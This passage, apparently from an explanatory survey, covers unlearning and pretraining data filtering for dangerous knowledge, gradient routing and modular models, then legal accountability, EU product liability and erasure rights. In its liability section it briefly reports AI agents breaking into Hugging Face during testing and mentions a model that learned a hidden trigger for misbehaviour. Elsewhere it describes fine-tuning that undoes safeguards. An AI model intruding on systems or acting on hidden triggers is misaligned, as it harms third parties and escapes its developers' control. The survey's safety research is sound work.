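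Before unlearning, Li, Zhu and colleagues look for entities that overlap by accident. Afterwards, they restore the damaged ones using a similar projection and a penalty that pushes the shared representations apart. This recovered much of the lost knowledge, but in 10 of 12 tests it also brought back some of what unlearning had removed, raising scores on that knowledge by up to 0.29.

### Overlap in the model and dependence in the subject

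Reducing overlap can't prevent damage when wanted and unwanted knowledge depend on the same facts. A chemistry student needs to know which common substances react violently together, and so does someone who wants to cause harm. If a developer removes that knowledge, the model gets worse at chemistry even if it stores each fact separately. Rinberg and colleagues call some side effects unavoidable for a similar reason, citing an argument by Barez and colleagues that models can rebuild a removed capability from harmless pieces of knowledge. Removing the capability thoroughly would require removing those pieces too.

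Comparison with a model trained without the unwanted material can separate the two kinds of damage:

total loss = (original score − retrained score) + (retrained score − unlearned score).

Suppose a model scores 80 on a chemistry exam, a model trained without the dangerous material scores 74, and the unlearned model scores 60. Six of the 20 lost points reflect how parts of the subject depend on each other, because the remaining text couldn't teach the model what it needed for those questions. The other 14 were avoidable, because training without the dangerous material didn't lose them. The split depends on which texts the developer counts as dangerous.

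Overlap in the model doesn't necessarily explain all of the avoidable side effects, since the unlearning method may have the wrong target. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) shows this for gradient ascent when the forget set and the retain set are statistically related. If the forget set is a random sample, a model retrained without it should do about as well on it as on new data. For a forget set of 1,000 examples, the chance that the two accuracies differ by five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. Pushing accuracy on the forget set far below accuracy on new data therefore moves the model away from the retrained one.

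They find such failures even in logistic regression, which has no hidden neurons where features could overlap. A model with one weight shows how this can happen. Suppose it predicts a single length, w, from ten measurements. Nine of them average 10 cm, and the tenth, which the developer must remove, is 12 cm. Least squares gives w = 10.2 with all ten measurements and w = 10 without the tenth. Now suppose the developer instead minimises the average squared error on the nine minus half the squared error on the tenth. The minimum satisfies

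(w − 10) − ½(w − 12) = 0,

so w = 8. The unlearned model is 2 cm from the retrained one, while the original was only 0.2 cm away. All ten measurements concern the same length, so no better representation could separate them, but a method that aimed for the retrained answer would cause no damage.

*Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) analyses how strongly the forget examples can move a model's outputs on themselves and on the retained examples. In the one-weight model, the two effects are equal because every prediction is w. In a larger network, a better representation could reduce the effect on retained examples when the subjects are unrelated, such as Nintendo and a name with no connection to it.

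Even if a model stored two subjects separately, a developer would still have to decide whether it should know a fact that both subjects need at all. The model could store the fact about violent reactions twice, once for chemistry and once for dangerous uses, and the developer could delete the second copy without harming the model's knowledge of chemistry. But anyone could still get the fact by asking a chemistry question.

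## Can models be trained so that parts can later be removed?

The masking that Wybitul and colleagues used to vary the overlap between subjects was originally a way to remove knowledge. It concentrates a topic in a few weights, which a developer can then delete. Leaving the topic out of the training data is simpler, and any method of separating knowledge inside a model has to be compared with that.

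### Leaving the data out

A model trained without data on a topic has no hidden knowledge of it for later training to uncover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist. A strong version discarded all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the final stage of training, a weaker version used a classifier to check the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

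O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on biology questions from the WMDP benchmark. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on these four-option questions, so a model can do well without knowing any biology. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a second test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance level on this second test, and they did no worse than the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

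The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo earlier safeguards. One such safeguard is circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores.

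Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the prompt included the abstract of a biology paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking blocked this, so the two methods complement each other. But even the combination failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and put the abstract in the prompt.

Frontier developers have published much less about filtering. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed documents that a classifier linked to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Harmless abilities did not drop significantly. The effect was small partly because the unfiltered model scored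 only 8.7 points above chance. They did not test whether fine-tuning or prompting would restore the lost knowledge.

Their results also show that it is hard to judge a filter in advance. A classifier based on a much larger model was the best at recognising harmful documents in an artificial test set. But when they added it as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on harmful questions than the one trained on unfiltered data, perhaps because real web pages differ from the artificial documents.

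According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI has reported filtering hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of a model with public weights. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies reveal very little about this work.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Discarding a whole document can waste a lot of useful text. An article on hydroponic farming, for example, may mention salmonella in only one sentence. Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, using models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, the model still read the medical tokens but was never trained to predict them. In the other, they also replaced those tokens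 with a placeholder.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest model size, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's training computation when tokens were replaced, and about 1/30 when documents were filtered. The effect of filtering grew with model size. The models trained with token replacement scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse at biology, but no worse at other subjects.

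They also compared how well token replacement and RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, resist relearning. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token replacement needed 13 times as many medical tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model as one unlearned with RMU.

A small classifier can do most of the labelling. Rathi and Radford used features from a sparse autoencoder to label a sample of medical tokens, then trained a classifier with 224 million parameters on 8.2 million labelled tokens. They found that filtering is sensitive to labelling errors. A poor classifier can still work if the developer sets it to remove anything doubtful, but this also removes more harmless text, so the model needs more training to compensate.

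### Reserving weights for a topic

Filtering produces one model without the topic. A developer who also wants a version for, say, approved virologists has to train a second model. Gradient routing, introduced by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, aims to get both from one training run by controlling which weights each example can change. Their method for language models has three steps:

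1. Add new neurons to certain layers.
2. Train the model from scratch with all neurons active. For chosen tokens in the forget set, block or reverse the updates to the original neurons in those layers, so that the new neurons do most of the learning. All other text updates the whole model as usual.
3. Delete the new neurons, then briefly fine-tune the model on the retain set to repair the damage.

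In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. In every layer of the model they trained on Wikipedia, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. The table shows what happened to each kind of example.

| Example | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
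|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Normal | Compute all gradients, then set those for the ordinary weights to zero | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as another subject | Reserved weights set to zero | Normal | Ordinary weights only |
| Unlabelled | Normal | Normal | All weights |

After training, they permanently set the reserved weights to zero. The training described in the second row of the table prepares the model for this, because it teaches the ordinary weights to work without the reserved ones.

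The two methods block learning at different points. Cloud and colleagues stop the error signal at the neurons' activations, which also changes the gradients that reach earlier layers. Shilov and colleagues let the signal pass through the whole network, then discard the unwanted gradients. In their tests on a model trained in two languages, their newer method made the model forget more and damaged it less at every rate of labelling error.

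### Absorption

A developer who has labels for a topic could simply use them to filter the data, but no set of labels is complete, so the filter would let through the harmful documents that the labels miss. Gradient routing can still direct much of what the model learns from these documents into the reserved weights. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption and suggest that it happens in three stages. First, labelled examples create useful features in the reserved weights. Those features then help the model predict unlabelled text on the same topic. As a result, there is less error left for the ordinary weights to correct.

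A model with two weights shows how this can work. Suppose its output on a topic is r + af and should be 1. Here r is an ordinary weight, f is a reserved weight, and a is how strongly the reserved part responds to the topic. Both weights start at 0. Labelled examples change only f, and unlabelled ones change both. If training mixes the two kinds evenly and takes small steps, it ends with

r = u / (u + a²),

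where u is the share of the topic's examples that have no label. Deleting f leaves an output of r. If u = 0.2 and a = 1, this is 0.17, and if a = 3, it is only 0.02. A filter would discard the labelled examples, but the other 20% could still raise r all the way to 1.

Absorption also requires the reserved part to be active when the model trains on unlabelled text. DEMix, an earlier design, has separate experts for different kinds of data and uses only one at a time. When Cloud and colleagues left some of the forget set unlabelled, DEMix's ordinary expert learned the topic from it, and deleting the other expert did not remove that knowledge.

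In one experiment, researchers routed a single word, "California", to one dimension of a model's activations. Words they had not routed, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", also ended up closely aligned with that dimension. Shilov and colleagues found more direct evidence by measuring gradients. When they turned the masks off in a trained model, examples from the forget set still changed the reserved weights proportionally more than the ordinary weights.

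They also measured how much knowledge leaks into the ordinary weights. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set, and left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English stories and only 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Larger models leaked less, but the largest in this test was still tiny by current standards.

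### Results on biology and virology

Cloud and colleagues first tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million parameters, trying to remove stories that mention forests or trees. When some of these stories were unlabeled, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 of the stories. When all of them were labeled, filtering held up best under retraining. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

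They then tried a model with 700 million parameters, routing only 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved neurons at first raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on biology papers from the WMDP forget set (by 1.69). After a short round of training on web text to repair the damage, and retraining on two of the papers, the loss was still 0.18 higher on the papers but only 0.03 higher on web text. Leaving the 20 words out of the measurement hardly changed the result, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

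Shilov and colleagues compared masking against two ways of filtering the training data for the 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model. One filter removed biology articles, and the other also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A higher figure means the model is weaker on that subject, which is the aim only for biology.

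| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | About 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out biology and related subjects | About 95% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models gained general knowledge because the same amount of training covered fewer subjects. Masking removed more biology than either filter, probably because articles on other subjects also contain some biology. But it also removed much more knowledge of related subjects than the narrower filter did. Whether the extra removal justifies that loss depends on how dangerous the last few percent of knowledge about the topic would be.

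Relearning biology took 350 fine-tuning steps after masking, 325 after the narrower filter, 350 after the broader one and only 50 after RMU. The masked model may have resisted relearning partly because its general knowledge was slightly worse. When Shilov and colleagues stopped training a filtered model early, so that its general knowledge was as poor as the masked model's, the two relearned biology at about the same rate in the later stages of fine-tuning.

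### Several modules in one model

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends gradient routing to several topics at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each topic to every feed-forward layer, alongside a large core that is always active. Text on virology, for example, passes through both the core and the virology module. Training on this text always updates the module, but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Ordinary text always updates the core, sometimes with a random module switched on, so that the core learns to work with or without it. The developer can then remove a topic by switching off its module.

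The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The training data had 40 million tokens on each topic and 16 billion tokens of other text. One GRAM model closely matched five separately trained models, one with none of the topics and four with one topic each, using a fifth of the training computation. Several modules could also be active together without interfering with each other, so four modules allow 16 versions of the model.

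A simpler method did about as well as GRAM when every document had a label. It trains the core on filtered data, then uses LoRA to add a small adapter for each topic. But the adapters worked less well in combination, and they did worse than GRAM when half the training data had no labels. Roland and colleagues scored each model by the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss, so lower scores on removed topics are better. GRAM scored 0.60, while filtering and the adapters both scored 0.85.

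They also trained models ranging from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As size increased, both GRAM and filtering removed more of the unwanted topics relative to an ordinary model, with little change in performance on general text. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which they can pick up from any text, while large ones learn more about specific topics. At 2 and 5 billion parameters, they trained only one model with each method. They also did not test whether the separation survives later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions.

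### Experts from separate data owners

GRAM's developer needs all the data in one place, but some owners will not hand theirs over. *FlexOlmo* (2025) proposes having each owner train an expert on their own data. A developer later combines these experts with a general one trained on public data. A routing rule, which needs no joint training, sets how much each expert contributes to an answer. If an owner withdraws, the developer can remove their expert without retraining the rest.

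This resembles the sharded training described earlier, except that the data is divided by owner instead of at random. If no other expert learned from an owner's data, dropping that owner's expert should remove the data's influence completely. Removing a single record would still mean retraining the expert that learned from it. Nobody has to label topics in advance, since each owner knows which data is theirs. But because the data is divided by owner and not by topic, dropping a medical publisher's expert would not necessarily remove medical knowledge from the model, since the public data may cover it too.

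In tests with seven specialised datasets, adding the experts improved results by an average of 41% over the general expert alone. The combined model also did better than a standard mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same computation.

### Keeping facts outside the weights

A developer can also keep facts in a searchable store and have the model look them up. The developer can then remove a fact by deleting a document, without changing the model's weights. For filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive knowledge. This would make use of filtered models' ability to use information in a prompt, which is a weakness when anyone can supply the text.

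Their test with abstracts is encouraging but easy, because they designed the questions so that someone with no expertise could answer them after reading the abstract. A researcher who needs to combine many papers or notice a mistake in one may need a model that has learned the subject. The developer also has to keep the stored facts out of the training data, or deleting a document from the store will leave a copy in the weights. Looking facts up adds work to every answer, because the model has to search for the text and read it.

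### Does separation have to cost performance?

One would expect separation to make models worse, because a network learns efficiently by applying what it learns from one example to others, and blocking updates between subjects prevents some of this. The effects on performance measured so far are mixed.

| Method | What needs a label | Extra cost | Loss of wanted ability | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
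| Document filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | Each document | Under 1% of training, plus a new model for each version | None found on unrelated subjects | 6.9 billion parameters |
| Token filtering (Rathi and Radford) | Each token | A small fraction of pretraining, plus a new model for each version | Slight, in biology | 1.8 billion |
| Selective gradient masking (Shilov and colleagues) | Documents on the topic and some on other subjects | 5–6% more training for the same general knowledge | Considerable, in related subjects | 254 million |
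| GRAM (Roland and colleagues) | Each document, though half can be enough | Up to 10% more active weights in feed-forward layers | Little on general text | 5 billion |

Boglioni and colleagues also used gradient masks on a model with 7 billion parameters and saw little change in its general abilities. However, they applied the masks to this model only during continued pretraining, not from the start.

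The argument is right about complete separation. In experiments on a set of children's stories, Roland and colleagues found that DEMix did only as well on general stories as an ordinary model a quarter of the way through training. Each DEMix expert had to learn basic language again from its own data. GRAM, which has a shared core, did as well as an ordinary model 94% of the way through training, close to the 96% for filtering.

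Strict masking also makes the model worse at the topic itself. Before Shilov and colleagues deleted the reserved weights, their Wikipedia model did only as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computation, so it could not serve as the full version for approved users. When they let biology articles also update some of the shared weights, this gap fell to 30%. Deletion then removed slightly less of the model's biology knowledge, leaving a gap of 88% instead of 99%.

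GRAM probably avoids most of this problem because the sharing goes mainly one way. The virology module can use everything the core has learned about language and science, while the core depends little on a module trained on 0.25% of the data. Two large subjects that depend on each other would be harder to separate, and no one has tried to separate, say, physics from mathematics. Roland and colleagues accept that when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap substantially, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method.

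Sharing also limits how much any of these methods can remove. On the children's stories, models trained without a category still did as well on it as an ordinary model 78% of the way through its training, because the other stories taught them most of what they needed. A model that never saw a document about a dangerous subject might likewise still have some of the ability.

All topic-based methods also require the developer to choose the topics before training. Removing a virology module doesn't help if the danger turns out to be in another field, or if someone whose name appears throughout the ordinary text asks for their data to be deleted. The developer would then have to retrain the model or use an unlearning method designed for finished models.

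## Who answers for a fault whose cause cannot be isolated?

When a model harms someone, its developers may be unable to say which weights or training documents caused it. A court can still find out who chose the data, who tested the model and who sold it, because people made those decisions and often wrote them down. Deciding who answers for a fault usually requires much less knowledge of the network's internals than explaining the fault does.

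### Blame, accountability and liability

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that growing reliance on computers was eroding accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies her argument to machine learning. It starts from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, in which people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through a faulty action. It adds the political scientist Mark Bovens's view of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or the people harmed. The actor owes the forum explanations, and the forum can question the actor and may impose penalties. Liability is the narrower duty to compensate a victim, and someone can be liable without being to blame.

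Suppose a company takes a general image model from another developer, fine-tunes it to recognise skin cancer and sells it as an app. The app classifies a man's cancerous mole as harmless, and the tumour grows. To blame someone in Feinberg's sense, he has to find a faulty action that caused the missed diagnosis. But the company may be accountable to him in Bovens's sense, and so owe him an explanation, before anyone knows the cause.

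### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Nissenbaum's first barrier is "many hands", the difficulty of telling whose contribution caused the harm when many people contribute to a system. In 1996 these people were mostly programmers, suppliers of software modules and makers of hardware. Machine learning adds the people who define the task, collect the data, run the training, pick the best version and monitor it afterwards. Many products also start from another company's pretrained model, which is the work of many people and has no single intended use. If the app misses tumours on dark skin, the fault might lie in the general model, in the photographs used for fine-tuning or in a decision to check only average accuracy.

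The second barrier is the "bug", an error that software makers present as a natural hazard. As debugging tools improve, errors once excused as unavoidable can look careless. But machine learning has revived the excuse, because no useful statistical model is always right. If the app classifies 94% of moles correctly, its developer expects 600 mistakes in every 10,000 and can call any one of them normal. The accuracy figure doesn't show who decided that 94% was good enough, or whether most of the mistakes affect one group of patients.

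People can also use the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet helped cause the harm but intended nothing. A developer may more respectably blame mathematics or chance, pointing out that the errors stay within a proven limit or that training is random. Cooper and colleagues cite a study in which changing only the order of the training examples had a surprisingly large effect on a tumour-detection model. But people still chose to accept the limit and to sell the result of one training run. A developer can also switch between excuses, calling a misdiagnosis a bug when the patient complains and expected behaviour when a regulator asks about bugs.

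The fourth barrier is ownership without liability. Companies claim strong property rights over their software while their terms of service disclaim responsibility for what it does. Some refuse independent audits, citing trade secrecy, or blame the user, as happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. In a recent case from banking, JPMorgan leaves the losses caused by an AI agent with the client, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

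### Tracing harm to a decision

Despite these barriers, Cooper and colleagues call tracing harm through the pipeline "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier". The evidence supports this better for the stages of a pipeline than for the weights of a network. Crowd workers could measure how much each model in the image captioner mattered by correcting that model's output, and OpenAI traced its models' mentions of goblins to a reward for one personality. Inside a network, ablations can miss a cause when another compensates for its removal, and influence scores poorly predict the effect of deleting a single document.

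For accountability, though, the stage of development is usually the right level to examine, because people make decisions about stages rather than individual weights. In the skin cancer app, someone decided to fine-tune the model on a particular set of photographs. An expert can test whether that decision mattered by fine-tuning the general model on different photographs, repeating this with several random seeds and comparing the error rates. Cooper and colleagues similarly recommend audits at each stage, because auditing only the finished system makes it harder to connect a harm with the decision that led to it.

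Retraining a model with one stage corrected can test whether that stage caused an error, but repeating the pretraining of a leading model is rarely affordable. Two stages may also each be enough to cause the error, so it remains if only one is corrected. If a different company handled each stage, a rule that excused any company whose work, corrected alone, would not have prevented the error would excuse both.

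### "No one can say which part failed, so no one is at fault"

This argument holds only if responsibility has to follow the error's path through the network. Under strict liability it doesn't, because a company must compensate people for certain harms even if nobody shows that it was careless. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for harms that many people contributed to, because otherwise the harm is treated as bad luck and the victims bear the cost. They would place the cost on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

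Strict liability can encourage prevention even when nobody understands the fault. Suppose another round of testing would cost the app's developer €100,000 and prevent three injuries, each costing €50,000 in compensation. A developer who has to pay that compensation saves €50,000 by testing, while one who doesn't loses €100,000. The developer can make this calculation without knowing which weights would have caused the injuries.

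The argument also fails against duties to test, document and monitor. If the company never tested the app on dark skin, that is a fault regardless of what happened in the weights. The man would still have to connect that fault to his injury by showing that a proper test would probably have revealed the problem and led the company to fix it or warn users. An expert can help settle this by running the test now on the version the company sold.

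Strict liability and duties to test each have a weakness that the other partly covers. A company under strict liability may pay, or let its insurer pay, without explaining or correcting anything. A company that meets every duty to test may still cause harm, because tests can miss faults that appear only with a particular cue, as with the model that learned from recipes to misbehave when prompts mentioned fishing.

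The argument has some force against blaming individuals, since an engineer who followed good practice at one stage may have contributed to the error without doing anything wrong. But it doesn't excuse the company that combined the stages and sold the result.

### Product liability in the EU

The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), includes software in its definition of a product and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Each member state has to write the rules into national law, and some are late. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the law covers AI systems. Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according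 to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When judging this, a court has to consider any ability of the product to go on learning after its release. An injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Several rules make this possible without an explanation of the network:

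- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect.
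- If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for instance because of technical complexity, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose the skin cancer app originally missed 6 of every 100 tumours, and an update raised this to 9. If a court finds the updated app defective, it will presume that the defect caused the man's missed diagnosis. The manufacturer could answer that the old version would have missed most of the same tumours. If the new version misses everything the old one missed, the share of its misses that the update caused is

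(new rate − old rate) / new rate = (9 − 6) / 9 = 1/3.

On these figures alone, the update probably made no difference to the man. But if the manufacturer has kept the old version, an expert can run it on his photograph. If the old version recognises the tumour and the new one doesn't, the update made the difference, even if nobody can say which weights were responsible.

Under the Directive, if a defect in the general model made the app defective, the model's developer and the app company can both be liable, and the man can claim the full amount from either. The companies then settle their shares between themselves. A company that substantially modifies another's product, outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market also counts as a manufacturer. A company cannot use a contract, including its terms of service, to remove its liability to the injured person.

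Developers might use entanglement as a defence for almost any fault in a neural network. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. But the defect is the lack of safety, not its cause inside the network. Testing on enough patients would reveal a high rate of missed tumours even if nobody could explain it. The defence is more plausible for misbehaviour that appears only in response to a cue that nobody had reason to try.

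The European Parliament and Council excluded some harms from the Directive. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or damage to data that they don't use for work at all. As ActuIA points out, someone who loses money because an AI agent made a bad trade has no claim under the Directive. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

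The Directive would not have helped Hugging Face either, a company that OpenAI's agents broke into in the summer of 2026. When harm happens during testing, a manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that it had not sold the product or put it into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate about who should answer for harm before commercial release.

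The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook, although parts of it were not yet in force.

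### Requests for erasure

Someone who asks a company to delete personal data doesn't have to show that a model made a mistake. The EU's right to erasure, in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has exceptions, such as some uses in the public interest. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often read this right as covering trained models as well as training files. Lawyers still dispute that reading. According to the paper, deleting a whole model because one person asked would probably take the right too far.

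If the right does cover the model, it is unclear how completely the company must remove the data. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, in *Forget Me Not?* (2026), found no definitive guidance from data protection authorities on this point. They think regulators might accept a reasonable effort with the best available methods, even if a small chance of a leak remained. A model that still gave someone's exact home address after unlearning would probably break the law.

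Retraining a leading model can also take longer than the law allows for responding to a request. Under the GDPR, a company generally has one month to tell people what it has done about their request, and can extend this by two months. Businesses in California have 45 days, which they can extend to 90. Hutson and colleagues therefore discuss collecting requests and handling them in scheduled updates, which regulators may have to permit explicitly.

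Some courts have accepted suppression in place of deletion. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to stop showing people in the EU certain links when they searched for a person's name, but Google didn't necessarily have to delete the underlying information. Language models are only partly comparable, because a search engine stores its links separately and can reliably block a chosen one. Hutson and colleagues argue that teaching a model to refuse isn't erasure in the strict legal sense, because the data still influences the weights.

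Even after a person's data is completely removed from a model, the model can still infer private facts about them. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's records. A user supplies that person's address and other details, and the model infers an illness from what it learned about similar people. The company has deleted the person's records, and everyone else may have consented to the use of their data, but the person still loses privacy. Blocking the answer would help in this case, but removing more of the person's data would not.

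### Orders to delete a whole model

US authorities have sometimes avoided having to separate data from a model by requiring the company to delete the whole model. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face recognition models trained on users' images. In 2022, a settlement required Kurbo to delete models trained on children's data. Hutson and colleagues explain that this remedy, called algorithmic disgorgement, prevents a company from keeping the benefit of data it had no right to use.

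To make such an order, a regulator has to know that the data was used in training, but not how it changed the weights. The company also loses what the model learned from lawful data. The legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues that the penalty can be grossly disproportionate when the unlawful data was a tiny part of the total. He wants courts to consider how culpable the company was, how much the unlawful data contributed to the model and whether a milder remedy was available.

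Contribution is the hardest of these to measure. A court can count the unlawful records, but their share of the data doesn't reliably indicate how much they affected the model. Removing one of ten copies of an example changes very little, while a few unusual records may teach a model something it could not have learned from the rest of the data. Entanglement therefore makes a proportionate remedy hard to calculate, even though the harshest remedy is easy to specify.

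Deleting a model can also leave behind other models derived from it. A company might fine-tune a copy before the order arrives, or train another model on the first one's outputs. The Everalbum order covered any models or algorithms developed with the improperly obtained data, but an inspector can enforce such a requirement only with a record of which models were derived from which.

### Removing data and preventing outputs

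Bogen and colleagues argue that policymakers use "unlearning" for two different goals. Removal takes the effect of chosen training data out of a model, while suppression keeps certain content out of its outputs, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the other.

Removing material from training data can fail to prevent an output. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, used only images with Creative Commons licences, so the training data contained no unlicensed copies of official Mickey Mouse pictures. The model can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because the data included people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. Suppressing an output, by contrast, requires the system as a whole to keep information that the developer might have removed from the model, because a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman.

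US copyright law makes suppression even harder. An output may infringe if its expression is "substantially similar" to a protected work, which no algorithm can judge reliably. A parody may be lawful even if it looks much like the original, and judges themselves struggle to tell lawful works from infringing ones. A filter strict enough to catch every infringing picture would therefore block lawful ones too.

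A developer accused of copying an artist's work might retrain the model without it and, if the new model still produces a similar picture, claim that the work didn't cause the output. Bogen and colleagues reject this reasoning because other people's copies and adaptations of the work may remain in the data. An artist who shows that the retrained model produces something different has a better argument, but two training runs on identical data can also give different pictures. Averaging over many runs, as researchers do for memorisation scores, would account for this randomness but not for the remaining copies, and few artists could pay for it.

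Copyright law also raises the question of whether a model's weights are an unlawful copy or adaptation of the works it learned from. If only the outputs infringe, suppressing them may be enough, but if the weights infringe, the infringement continues however well the filter works. Bogen and colleagues don't address the status of the weights, though they note that US courts had until then rejected claims that models were derivative works. US courts can order infringing material destroyed, so a ruling that the weights infringe could lead to the destruction of a whole model.

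Bogen and colleagues doubt that anyone can sensibly define which data to remove to rid a model of dangerous knowledge, since even a high school chemistry course contains enough to work out the formulas of some toxic molecules. Changing the weights also can't control what people do with an answer, and a user who already has a recipe from elsewhere may need only one harmless-looking explanation from the model.

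The paper advises judges and policymakers to decide what counts as a reasonable best effort for each purpose. A company that removed the specified data and took sensible steps to block related outputs might then avoid a large fine if something similar still appeared. This standard is workable when perfect results are impossible, but it could reward a company for following a procedure that achieves little. Hutson and colleagues warn that a company might run an unlearning algorithm and formally comply, yet still leave a person's privacy at risk.

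Defenders of unlearning accept most of the criticism but see it as a partial remedy that is less drastic than deleting a model. They would use exact or certified methods for legally significant deletions and filters for everyday protection, and would match the severity of the remedy to the harm. An order that relies on filters should state that they control outputs and do not fulfil a duty to delete.

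Yoon and colleagues give a practical reason to distinguish suppression from deletion. Several papers have used the TOFU benchmark without comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one, so a method that merely blocks the answers can count as successful unlearning. A regulator who accepted such a score as proof of deletion would have evidence only that the answers were suppressed.

Bogen and colleagues also predicted that technical solutions were unlikely to improve much soon. This has been fairly accurate for finished models, since most methods for removing knowledge still leave some of it recoverable or damage knowledge the model should keep. The prediction was too pessimistic for models that developers design from the start to make knowledge removable, such as those with separate modules for virology and cybersecurity.

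### Records for an outsider

An outsider with good records can assign responsibility without separating the weights. The table lists the most useful kinds.

| Record | What an outsider can learn from it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Data lineage: the source, legal basis and date of each dataset, and the models trained on it | Whether disputed data went into a model or its descendants, and who supplied it | How much the data influenced an output |
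| Checkpoints, with the code and settings for each run | Which stage or update introduced a fault | Who decided on the change |
| Change log, with the reason for each change and the person who approved it | Who made a decision and what they expected | Whether the change caused the harm |
| Evaluations, including failed ones | What the developer knew before release and which cases it left out | Faults that appear only outside the tests |
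| Monitoring logs and complaints | When the developer could have noticed a problem and how quickly it acted | Harm that nobody reported |

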